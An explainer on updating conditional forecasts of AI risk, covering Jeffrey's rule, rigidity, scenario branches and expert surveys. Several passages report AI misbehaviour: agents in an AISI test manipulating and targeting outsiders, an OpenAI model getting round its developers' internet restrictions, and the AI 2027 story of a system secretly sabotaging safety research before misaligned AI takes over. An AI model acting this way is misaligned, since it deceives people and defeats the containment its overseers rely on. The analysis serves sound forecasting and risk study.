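The two forecasters agree about what each kind of "yes" means, even though their figures in the bottom row differ by a factor of more than two. Once they know which kind of case has occurred, neither should use those figures. The worried forecaster should be at 5% after a technicality, and the sceptic should be at 20%, three times their original figure, after an alarming case.

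Real forecasters probably also disagree about how bad an alarming case would be, but a single number for P(U|C) doesn't distinguish the two disagreements. Forecasters could take a minute to write a sentence beside each conditional forecast describing the case they pictured, so that they can tell later whether the number applies.

### What happened, or when

Sometimes a forecaster expected the event and is surprised only by its date. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study gave the power-seeking question a 38% chance of a "yes" by 2050. If they had spread that chance evenly over the 27 years from 2024 through 2050, the chance of a "yes" by the end of 2026 would have been about 4%. A "yes" in 2026 would therefore have surprised them mainly because it was early.

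An event's date can provide nearly all of the evidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening by 2050 whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but its chance of happening by the end of 2026 is 50% if AI advances quickly and 5% if it advances slowly. Learning only that the event happened by 2050 doesn't help a forecaster tell whether progress is fast or slow, but learning that it happened by the end of 2026 favours fast progress by ten to one. How much this should change the forecast of catastrophe depends on how much more dangerous the forecaster thinks fast progress is.

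Rosenberg and colleagues studied a dispute that was largely about dates. An early capability jump would count against the sceptics' dates more than against their list of possible events.

### How it happened

AISI had made bad behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task legitimately. These conditions make the incident weaker evidence about ordinary use. But in some other runs the agent targeted outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

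The response was also mixed. AISI received its first alert on 28 July and ended every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system built to watch the test. AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

What the agent believed also matters. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false. An agent that attacks what it believes is a dummy target is less worrying than one that knows its target is a person. AISI's report on the July incident doesn't settle which the agent believed, because the analysis gave mixed results. One way to find out would be to replay the scenario and tell the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. If that didn't lower the rate of attacks, a forecaster who had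 given the incident less weight because the agent was probably confused should restore much of that weight.

The 19 actions are also not independent pieces of evidence, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### The two incidents against the criteria

The table compares the incidents with the power-seeking question and with the question about dangerous capabilities, which depends on a finding by METR or a similar project.

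| Requirement | AISI test, July | OpenAI pause, September |
|---|---|---|
| *Power-seeking:* the system cost at least $5 million | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| It showed one of the seven behaviours | Yes, attempted manipulation | Probably, getting round its developers' limits |
| Its developers then tried to disable or destroy it | No | Doubtful |
| *Capabilities:* METR or a similar project reached the finding | No | No |
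| The finding covered replication, acquiring resources and avoiding deactivation | No | No |

The cost threshold excludes almost nothing. The question writers noted an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, cost $35 million to train.

The AISI incident doesn't meet the last requirement of the power-seeking question. AISI stopped the runs and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, but Anthropic developed Mythos 5, and iTnews described the model after the incident as still on offer to invited customers. The incident is still substantial evidence, because it met the part of the condition about AI behavior, that AI systems will manipulate people without being asked to. The unmet part concerns a company's response. Anthropic may have thought the problem manageable, or it may have reacted too weakly. A forecaster who would have treated a shutdown as alarming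 can't also treat the lack of one as alarming.

The same incident comes much closer to meeting the conditions of a question that drew less attention, the "Deceptive behavior warning shot". That question would resolve "yes" if a company's or government's inquiry reported that a top AI company's system acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers. AISI is a government body and reported deception, but mainly of outsiders. The question would also resolve "yes" if a top AI company publicly reported that a state-of-the-art system it created behaved deceptively. Anthropic has said it plans to assess the AISI transcripts, and a finding of deception would probably be enough. However, the interviewee behind the question had imagined a system already in deployment, and this was a test with the filters off. So AISI's report alone doesn't quite meet the question's wording,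 and the incident only partly matches its substance. After any surprise, it's worth checking every question on the list, including the less well-known ones.

For the capabilities question, AISI arguably counts as a project similar to METR, but it did not find that the models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid deactivation. AISI shut them all down within the hour, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. The incident shows what a model was willing to try, but the question is about ability, and a model that could pass every test of self-replication might never attempt it unprompted.

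It would still be a mistake to count the incident as a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real-world demonstrations. July's events were a demonstration, though of deception rather than the capabilities in the question. The concerned group had expected to become somewhat less worried if those capabilities were not apparent by 2030, but each near miss makes that outcome less reassuring.

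OpenAI's pause is harder to judge. In one respect it fits the original power-seeking idea better than the AISI incident does, because the model's behaviour caused its developers to stop it. But OpenAI stopped a training run and then a whole class of work, including work on models that hadn't misbehaved, and it resumed within two weeks. The criteria don't specify how long a system has to stay disabled, or whether a model "circumvents" a restriction if it finds a gap in it while looking for search results.

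IANS quotes OpenAI as admitting that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The incident is therefore better evidence about containment than about power-seeking. It should lower confidence in similar assumptions at OpenAI and, to a lesser degree, elsewhere. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work after a scare. This pause was the second in three months, by KQED's count, so a third would be much less surprising.

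The pause does nothing to meet the condition in the capabilities question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published three weeks earlier, came closer. In it, the company judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, at which a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a formal finding about a dangerous capability, but it doesn't meet the condition because OpenAI made it rather than an outside evaluator, and because it doesn't cover replication or avoiding deactivation.

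### A probability that the condition holds

The result should be a probability, because a "yes" or "no" would hide any doubt about whether the event meets the condition. The September pause meets the letter of the power-seeking question only if getting round the restriction counts as one of the listed behaviours and a temporary stop counts as disabling the system. If the chance of the first is 80% and the chance of the second is 25%, the chance that the pause qualifies is 80% × 25%, or 20%. For the AISI incident, 2% seems generous, since Anthropic would have to have tried to disable Mythos 5 without the public knowing. Either incident would be enough, so the chance that the power-seeking condition has already been met is 1 − (0.80 × 0.98), or about 22%. The chance for the capabilities question is below 1%.

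These are judgements, and another careful reader might put the 22% at 10% or 40%. The figure is the chance that the condition holds, not a measure of how serious the incident was. AISI's incident gets 2%, though it is probably the more worrying of the two.

The 22% also applies only to the condition's literal wording. A forecaster whose conditional forecast assumed a real struggle between developers and their system should instead use the probability that September's events were such a struggle. Since the model was doing a search task and ended up at a chatbot, 3% would be a generous estimate.

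## Calculating the new probabilities through the tree

A forecaster who has decided how likely the condition is to hold can calculate the rest. With one condition and one outcome, as in the example of an incident before 2030, this takes a single step. Mistakes are easier to make when something else can happen between the condition and the outcome. A leap in AI capabilities changes the risk of harm and also the chance that governments intervene, and the new forecast has to include both changes.

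### A tree with two levels

The numbers in this tree are all invented. A forecaster gives a 10% chance to a capability jump, J, meaning that within two years some new model can do far more than the trend predicted. Strong regulation, R, has a 50% chance if there is a jump and a 20% chance if there isn't. The last event in the tree is serious harm caused by AI, H, and its probability depends on whether J and R happen.

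| Path | Chance of harm | Futures out of 10,000 | Futures with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then regulation | 4% | 500 | 20 |
| Jump, no regulation | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| No jump, regulation | 1% | 1,800 | 18 |
| No jump, no regulation | 2% | 7,200 | 144 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 232 |

Before anything happens, 232 of the 10,000 futures include serious harm, so P(H) is 2.3%. Of the 10,000, 2,300 include regulation, so P(R) is 23%.

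If the jump happens, only the top two rows remain. They contain 1,000 futures, 70 of them with harm, so the forecast triples to 7%. Averaging the two branches below J gives the same figure:

P(H|J) = P(R|J) × P(H|J and R) + P(not R|J) × P(H|J and not R) = 50% × 4% + 50% × 10% = 7%

The forecast of regulation has to be updated along with the risk of harm, because the old 23% was an average over futures with and without a jump, and those without one are now ruled out. Keeping the 23% would give a risk of 23% × 4% + 77% × 10%, or 8.6%, which is too high by almost a quarter. If the forecaster had expected a jump to make regulation less likely, perhaps because governments would be afraid of falling behind, the same mistake would make the answer too low.

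In this tree, even certain regulation would not bring the forecast after a jump back down to the original 2.3%. After a jump, the chance of harm is 10% minus 6 percentage points times the chance of regulation. News that raised the chance of a strong law from 50% to 80% would therefore lower the forecast from 7% to 5.2%. Certain regulation would lower it to 4%, which is twice the risk in a future with neither a jump nor a law.

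Estimating the effect of regulation without accounting for the jump can be misleading. In the table, regulation cuts the risk by 60% after a jump and by half without one. But harm occurs in 1.7% of futures with regulation and 2.5% of those without it, a difference of only a third, because regulation is more common after a jump, when harm is also more likely. If regulation had a 90% chance after a jump and a 10% chance otherwise, harm would occur in 2.5% of the regulated futures and 2.1% of the others. In that case, a forecaster who heard only that a strict law had passed should become more worried, even though the law reduces the risk with or without a jump.

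The tree needs seven numbers: one for the jump, two for regulation and four for harm. Once the jump is certain, only the chance of regulation after a jump and the risks of harm with and without that regulation affect the answer. If two people disagree about the 7%, they must disagree about at least one of these three numbers. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post about work done with Rajashree Agrawal, suggests that people who disagree should put their own probabilities on each other's trees. One person might think that regulation is only 10% likely after a jump, which gives 9.4% instead of 7%. Another might put the unregulated risk at 5%, which gives 4.5% instead of 7%. Different evidence would settle these disagreements, because the first is about politics and the second is about AI.

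### When nobody is sure that the event happened

So far the forecaster has known whether the jump happened. Real evidence often leaves some doubt, and people can't always say exactly what the evidence was. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives an example in *Decision*. He and his wife were walking on Broadway when they saw police, cameramen and a distinguished man with a moustache, who came over and shook hands. By the end they had no doubt that he was Mayor Dinkins, but Jeffrey couldn't have listed the sensations that convinced them. Someone who has read a dozen posts about a new model and watched two demonstrations may be similarly unable to list what convinced them.

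Jeffrey's rule covers this case. Write P for probabilities before the evidence and Q for probabilities after it. The new forecast is

Q(H) = Q(J) × P(H|J) + Q(not J) × P(H|not J)

The forecaster keeps the two conditional forecasts and changes only their weights. Without a jump, 162 of 9,000 futures include harm, so P(H|not J) is 1.8%. At 80% confidence that the jump happened, the new probability of harm is 80% × 7% + 20% × 1.8%, which is 6.0%. At 50% confidence it would be 4.4%. Each extra ten points of confidence adds about half a percentage point, and at 100% the probability is the same 7% as before.

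The 80% has to be the forecaster's final confidence, after accounting for how unlikely the jump seemed beforehand. Going from 10% to 80% means going from odds of 1:9 to 4:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 36. The reports would have to be 36 times as likely if the jump were real as if it weren't. Rumours and a company's own demonstration may be weaker evidence than that.

A source's reliability differs from the updated probability of a jump that Jeffrey's rule requires. Suppose a source reports a jump 80% of the time when one has happened and 20% of the time when none has. Its report has a likelihood ratio of four, which raises the probability of a jump from 10% to only 31% and the forecast of harm to 3.4%. Putting the source's 80% directly into Jeffrey's rule would give a forecast of 6.0%, because it would ignore the 10% prior.

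### Rigidity

Jeffrey's rule assumes rigidity, which means that the evidence does not change the conditional probabilities. In the tree, Q(H|J) stays at 7% and Q(H|not J) stays at 1.8%. The term comes from mechanics, where engineers can often treat rods as perfectly rigid. Jeffrey warns that the assumption holds only within rough limits, like the load limits of a bridge.

The assumption lets a forecaster reuse only an earlier estimate of how often harm follows a jump, not one of how often harmful futures include a jump. Before the evidence, 70 of the 232 harmful futures included a jump, so P(J|H) was 30%. Once the evidence raises the probability of a jump to 80%, P(J|H) rises to 94%.

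Jeffrey's rule is justified only when rigidity holds. Trpin (2019) explains in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* that, in that case, someone who updates in any other way will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) show in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* that, unless rigidity is assumed, Jeffrey's rule violates the norm that people should make their beliefs as accurate as possible. They derive a different rule for cases where rigidity fails.

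Rigidity fails when the evidence bears on harm independently of whether the jump happened. Suppose the 80% comes from a leak by an employee, who says the company made the jump and hid it from regulators. Even if the employee is wrong about the jump, the leak is some evidence that the company hides things, and a secretive company may be more dangerous with or without a jump. If the forecaster therefore raises the conditional forecasts to 9% with a jump and 3% without one, the new probability of harm is 80% × 9% + 20% × 3% = 7.8%, compared with 6.0% using the old conditional forecasts.

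Schwan and Stern (2017) give a test for rigidity in *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize*. The forecaster draws a diagram of what causes what, and rigidity holds if the uncertain event separates the evidence from the outcome in the diagram. If a jump leads to both a high test score and later harm, and nothing else connects the score to the harm, the forecaster can use the rule. The leak has a second connection to the harm, because secrecy could cause both.

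### Evidence that later turns out to be bad

Another difficulty arises when a forecaster later learns that the original evidence was unreliable. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. Learning afterwards that the lighting is tricky should reduce that confidence. But before the person looked, the bean's colour was independent of whether the lighting was tricky. Jeffrey's rule, applied only to "red" and "not red", preserves that independence, so the news about the lighting doesn't change the person's confidence that the bean is red.

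In the AI version, a model gets a high test score, and then news comes out that the test questions had leaked into its training data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a leak is 20% whether or not the model has made the jump. A model that has made the jump always gets the high score. One that hasn't gets it 10% of the time if the questions leaked and 1% of the time if they didn't.

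| | Futures out of 10,000 | Futures with the high score |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, questions leaked | 200 | 200 |
| Jump, no leak | 800 | 800 |
| No jump, questions leaked | 1,800 | 180 |
| No jump, no leak | 7,200 | 72 |

After the high score, 1,000 of the 1,252 remaining futures include a jump, so the forecaster should be 80% confident of one. If the forecaster then learns that the questions leaked, 380 futures remain, and 200 of them include a jump. Confidence in a jump should fall to 53%, and the forecast of harm should fall from 6.0% to 4.5%. If an audit instead finds no leak, confidence in a jump should rise from 80% to 92%.

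A forecaster who had recorded only "jump, 80%" and kept the old 20% chance of a leak both with and without a jump could not make this correction. The high score raised the chance of a leak, given no jump, from 20% to 71%, so rigidity failed for the leak. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies to Weisberg that the problem is the choice of possibilities, and that Jeffrey's rule handles such corrections if people apply it to a set for which rigidity holds. Here that means keeping all four rows. Forecasters should record why they believe the event happened as well as how strongly, at least when they can already think of something that would discredit the evidence.

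### Many weak reports

Jeffrey's rule can mislead when evidence arrives in pieces, even if rigidity holds. Trpin describes a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample contains one of two strains of bacteria. A certain characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of strain A and in every part of strain B. Freya starts with even odds, and the sample is in fact strain B. She inspects 40 different parts, and each time her imperfect instrument leaves her 70% sure that the characteristic is there. It is there every time, but if she follows Jeffrey's rule she ends up 99% sure that the sample is strain A.

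This happens because Freya expected to find the characteristic before she looked. With even odds between the strains, its chance of being in the first part was 87.5%, so ending up at 70% is a drop. Each inspection then favours the strain in which the characteristic is less common. Even if she starts out 99% sure of strain B, just two inspections lower her confidence to 53%.

Trpin concludes that people in this situation shouldn't use the rule. Freya can also avoid the trouble by treating each reading as a likelihood ratio. If a reading is 7/3 times as likely when the characteristic is present as when it is absent, it favours strain B by 7 to 6. Forty such readings would make her 99.8% sure of strain B, which is correct.

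AI forecasters often get a series of vague reports about the same model. Someone who enters "about 70%" after each one, without asking what they believed before it, could treat encouraging news as discouraging, or the reverse. It's safer to ask how many times more likely each report is if the jump happened than if it didn't, and to multiply those ratios, leaving out reports that repeat earlier ones.

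Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, concludes more generally from the failures of rigidity that rules like Jeffrey's are tools in the "art of judgment" and not valid rules of inference. He also argues that people can reasonably change a conditional belief without learning a new fact. For instance, a forecaster might think harder about what a jump would lead to and decide that 7% was too low. So before using the old branches, the forecaster should check whether they still seem right. Sometimes the surprise casts doubt on the whole tree, and then recalculating it is not enough.

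### A pilot with real forecasters

Few people have published conditional forecasts for more than one level of such a tree. METR and FRI collected some in a 2025 pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in forecasting AI. METR and FRI asked them whether AI that can do AI research would speed up further progress, and whether faster progress would have extreme effects on society.

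The first outcome was a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", a measure that combines increases in computing power with better algorithms. Its growth is how many times more computing power the older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model, allowing a team about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. The acceleration counts as happening if effective compute grows by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

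Ordinary signs of faster progress don't meet this definition. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently due to reasoning models. That makes a threefold acceleration more plausible, but progress can speed up without tripling its pace.

The table gives the medians for each group.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
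|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The superforecasters' forecast more than doubled on the assumption that AI systems would do better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, while the experts' forecast hardly changed. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so a change of half a point may reflect one person's small adjustment and doesn't show that each expert would move so little. METR cautions that some of the group figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

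Both groups would learn little from a different test result, AI scoring above human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected this by 2027, so it couldn't raise their forecasts much. That is only part of the explanation, because one participant put the chance of the result at 50% or more, which would still leave room for a forecast to almost double. The same participant added that developers might end up training to the test, and another thought the benchmark left out novelty and open-ended planning. Both concerns are reasons to think the likelihood ratio is close to one.

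METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. This is true if AI succeeds, because the gap would shrink from 12 points to 2.5, but the gap should grow if AI fails. If an expert and a superforecaster each had their group's median figures and both gave success a 30% chance, a failure would leave the expert at 19.8% and the superforecaster at 3.7%, a gap of 16 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two gaps average exactly 12 points, which is today's gap, so the two people shouldn't expect the projects to bring their forecasts together.

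### From faster progress to extreme events

The four extreme events included a doubling or halving of global energy consumption in a single year, and participants also considered disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups gave these events much higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The relative increases were similar, but a gap between the groups remained because the superforecasters' initial probabilities were so low.

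The groups also interpreted the condition differently. In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether the acceleration implied AGI, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing physical and technical barriers and human intervention.

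Chaining the two levels together shows how much success at month-long research should change forecasts of extreme events. A superforecaster who gives acceleration 8% and an extreme event 0.5% can give that event at most a 6.25% chance if acceleration occurs, because 8% × 6.25% = 0.5%. Success at the research projects raises the probability of acceleration to 18%, so by Jeffrey's rule the probability of the extreme event rises to at most 18% × 6.25%, or about 1.1%. For an expert who starts at 20% and 18%, the same calculation gives at most 18.5%.

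This calculation assumes rigidity, meaning that the projects affect the extreme events only by making acceleration more likely. AI that can do a month of research might also be dangerous in other ways, in which case the increases could be larger. On these figures, though, the superforecaster would still think an extreme event very unlikely after a spectacular research result, and the expert's estimate would stay about the same.

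The disagreement is therefore mainly about what fast progress would do to the world. Results from LEAP, FRI's larger expert panel, support this. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that experts and superforecasters tend to expect similar progress, with experts expecting more where they differ. The median expert forecast 92 gigawatts of very large data centres by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster 86, up from 36 in 2024.

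### Checking that the numbers fit together

The 6.25% comes from the same check as for red flags, that P(C) × P(U|C) can't exceed P(U). Dividing by P(U|C) gives the limit on how likely the condition can be:

P(C) ≤ P(U) / P(U|C)

Suppose a superforecaster gives threefold acceleration an 8% chance now and an 18% chance if AI succeeds at month-long research. Then the superforecaster can give that success at most an 8/18, or 44%, chance. For an expert whose corresponding probabilities are 20% and 20.5%, the limit is 98%, so it barely constrains the expert's forecast.

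Passing this check doesn't mean that the numbers are sensible. If the superforecaster gave AI exactly a 44% chance of succeeding at the projects, their forecasts would imply that acceleration is impossible without that success. At 40%, acceleration would have a 1.3% chance without it, and at 20% it would have a 5.5% chance. Working out the chance of acceleration without success is a better test than checking the limit alone, because the forecaster can ask whether they believe the result.

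When an event would lower the forecast, the same check applies to the chance that U doesn't happen. Someone whose forecast would fall from 25% to 2% after good news can give that news a probability of at most 75/98, or about 77%.

These limits apply to one person's beliefs at one time, but not to group medians, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. The three forecasters in this table are invented.

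| | P(U) | P(U\|C) | P(C) | Largest P(C) allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8% | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Ben | 1% | 18% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Cleo | 30% | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Median | 8% | 18% | 60% | 44% |

Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's forecasts are each consistent, but the medians break the rule. The bottom row combines Ana's 8%, Ben's 18% and Cleo's 60%, so it doesn't describe any one person's beliefs. If the superforecasters in the pilot had given month-long research success a median chance of 60%, that wouldn't have shown that any of them had made a mistake.

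The same problem affects every calculation that starts from published medians, including the ones above for a typical expert and superforecaster. A better method is to work through each participant's tree separately, then take the median of the results.

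## When the event fits no branch or shows that the model was wrong

The tree in the last section had a branch for the capability jump, but some events have no branch. Others have a branch that looked so improbable that the event should make the forecaster doubt the assumptions behind the whole tree. Forecasters can prepare by considering a few complete scenarios as well as single events, and by reserving some probability for futures that none of the scenarios describes.

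### Stories as branches

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, with a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its progress on algorithms by 50%. By early 2027, they are close to doing all of its programming, and China steals a copy of one. Research accelerates further as each system helps build a better successor. In September, staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging safety research, and they describe them in a memo. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to carry on.

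The story splits at that decision. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, misaligned AI systems gradually take over running the world, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control.

The writers produced the two endings in different ways, though together they look like a conditional tree with a single condition, the committee's decision. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step. Then they went back to the committee and wrote the most likely route from there to a future in which humans stay in control. The second ending therefore starts from a good outcome and fills in what probably came before it. Reading it as a forecast of what would follow a decision to slow down mixes up the two directions of a conditional probability.

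Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in Filan's *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the slowdown ending was an attempt to show what success would look like. The team also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of AI catastrophe, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". On either account, the risk of catastrophe after a decision to slow down is well above zero.

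Every detail also makes a story less probable. If a scenario makes five claims, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance. *AI 2027* makes far more than five claims. Its writers had to choose the AI systems' goals, for example, and Lifland recalls giving their choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They also chose the date. At publication, 2027 was the team's most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, and they have since revised them.

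A writer who picks the most likely event at every step makes the opposite mistake and ends up with too few surprises. Lifland imagines a world in which something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, though critics could then have criticized each one as far-fetched. A forecaster can therefore be surprised by a particular event without having been wrong about how many surprises to expect.

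### What a usable set needs

A forecaster can calculate with branches only if exactly one of them will come true, so they must not leave gaps or overlap, which would count the same future twice. Since nobody can describe every future, the forecaster needs a catch-all branch for the probability of everything the other branches leave out.

The two endings of *AI 2027* don't overlap, but a great many possible futures fit neither. To turn the endings into branches, the forecaster first has to remove most of the detail, because no real future will match it. The table shows these simplified branches with invented probabilities.

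| Branch | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research by 2030, its developers find strong signs of misalignment, and they carry on | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |
| The same, but they stop or slow down | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Anything else | 85% | 5% | 4.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.3% |

Someone who forgot the last row and treated the two stories as the only possibilities would assign them probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, and estimate the risk at 47%. This mistake is easy to make after reading two gripping endings and nothing about the other possibilities, which together have an 85% probability.

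A catch-all that large also suggests that the set of branches is incomplete. If the forecaster can describe part of the catch-all, that part should become a separate branch. For example, in July 2026 the same team recommended a path that appears in neither of its endings. As Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and development that the team expects to take one year would take perhaps a decade. A forecaster who thinks such a deal has a real chance should give it its own branch.

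### Slow, moderate or rapid

FRI's expert panel, LEAP, ran into several of these difficulties with one of its first questions, which described three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

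Critics objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. It included AI that handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of even that much progress by 2030 below one in a thousand, but the question had no option for less progress. Murphy and colleagues, however, had summarized this scenario as a plateau near current levels.

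One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would best match the world, so a future with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. The author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. The "best match" wording closes the gap, but it also makes "slow" a catch-all for everything from stagnation to substantial progress, and a forecast of harm conditional on "slow" has to average over that whole range. Each scenario also bundles several technologies that may not advance together. If AI transforms research while household robots still can't use a dishwasher, panelists will have to decide which matters more.

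The other objection was that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. These numbers can differ widely. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is 10% × 80% + 90% × 15%, or 21.5%. So an answer close to the published 23% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and at least one has said that he did.

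FRI corrected the report. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, quotes the new wording, in which the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. FRI asked about panelists' votes because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without a procedure for deciding whether it happened, and a panel vote provides one. A forecaster who wants both a belief they can act on and a score needs two questions, one about the world and one about the vote. The correction concerned one of 18 questions and doesn't affect LEAP's forecasts of measurable things such as electricity use.

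### Why a story seems likelier once someone has told it

Writing scenarios can also distort the probabilities. The main evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins summarizes the project behind the book, which ran for almost 20 years, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*. Experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. They did barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

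Tetlock also tested a technique that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. He had experts imagine a range of scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Their accuracy fell because they had also raised their forecasts of things that didn't happen. Foxes who specialized in the topic were affected most, because they could think of the most ways for each outcome to happen. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

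Tetlock's explanation is that someone who follows a story in which Quebec secedes, the Maritimes stay close to Ontario and Alberta leans toward the United States finds it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. The 158% is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens. The loss of accuracy depended on Canada staying in one piece, and if it had broken up, the same inflated forecasts would have looked accurate.

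Dividing every figure by the total would bring the sum back to 100%, and a scenario at 40% would fall to about 25%. That only works if all the branches are inflated by the same proportion, and the catch-all surely isn't inflated as much, because it has no story to make it seem more likely. It is safer to settle the broad probabilities first and then divide them among specific scenarios. A forecaster who has given "AI escapes human control by 2050" a 6% chance can write as many versions of it as they like, provided the versions' probabilities add up to 6%. If writing them reveals a route that the 6% had left out, the forecaster should deliberately raise the total and lower something else. The Good Judgment Project's training similarly encouraged forecasters to generate new futures while warning them about probabilities that add up to more than 1.

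### Moving weight from one model to another

A set of branches usually rests on a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how AI develops. A forecaster who isn't sure of the assumptions can use two models and give each a weight. As an invented example, suppose the forecaster gives 90% to a model in which AI advances gradually and 10% to one in which it advances in leaps, and then a large capability jump happens.

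| | Gradual model | Leaps model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the event | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of the event | 2% | 40% | |
| Weight × chance | 1.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Weight after the event | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| Chance of later harm | 1% | 10% | |

Each model's new weight is its share of the 5.8%. Before the event, the forecast of harm was 90% × 1% + 10% × 10%, or 1.9%. Afterwards it is 31% × 1% + 69% × 10%, or 7.2%. The forecast has nearly quadrupled, although neither model has changed. The chance of another such jump has also risen, from 5.8% to about 28%.

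The calculation assumes that the event changes the probability of each model but not the probability of harm under each model. This is the rigidity assumption again, applied to models instead of a condition. If the jump also frightens governments into regulating, the probability of harm under the leaps model might fall from 10% to 6%, and the combined forecast would be 4.4%. If the jump gives many people a dangerous capability, and the probability of harm under that model rises to 15%, the combined forecast would be 10.7%.

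The result depends most on the 40%, and forecasters who haven't written that figure down will be tempted to supply it later. Collins notes that many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. If the true figure had been 10%, the leaps model would have ended with a weight of 36% and the forecast of harm would be 4.2%. A model with a weight of zero can't gain weight whatever happens, which is a good reason to leave a few per cent on views that seem wrong but not absurd.

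Re-weighting doesn't help when the event was unlikely under every model. Suppose it had a 1% chance under both models, and the forecaster had reserved 5% of the weight for "some other model". If the event had a 20% chance under that other model, the model's weight should rise from 5% to 51%. If the event had a 5% chance, the weight should rise only to 21%. But the forecaster never specified the other model, so they have no sound basis for choosing between 20% and 5%.

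### Ortoleva's rule for dropping a model

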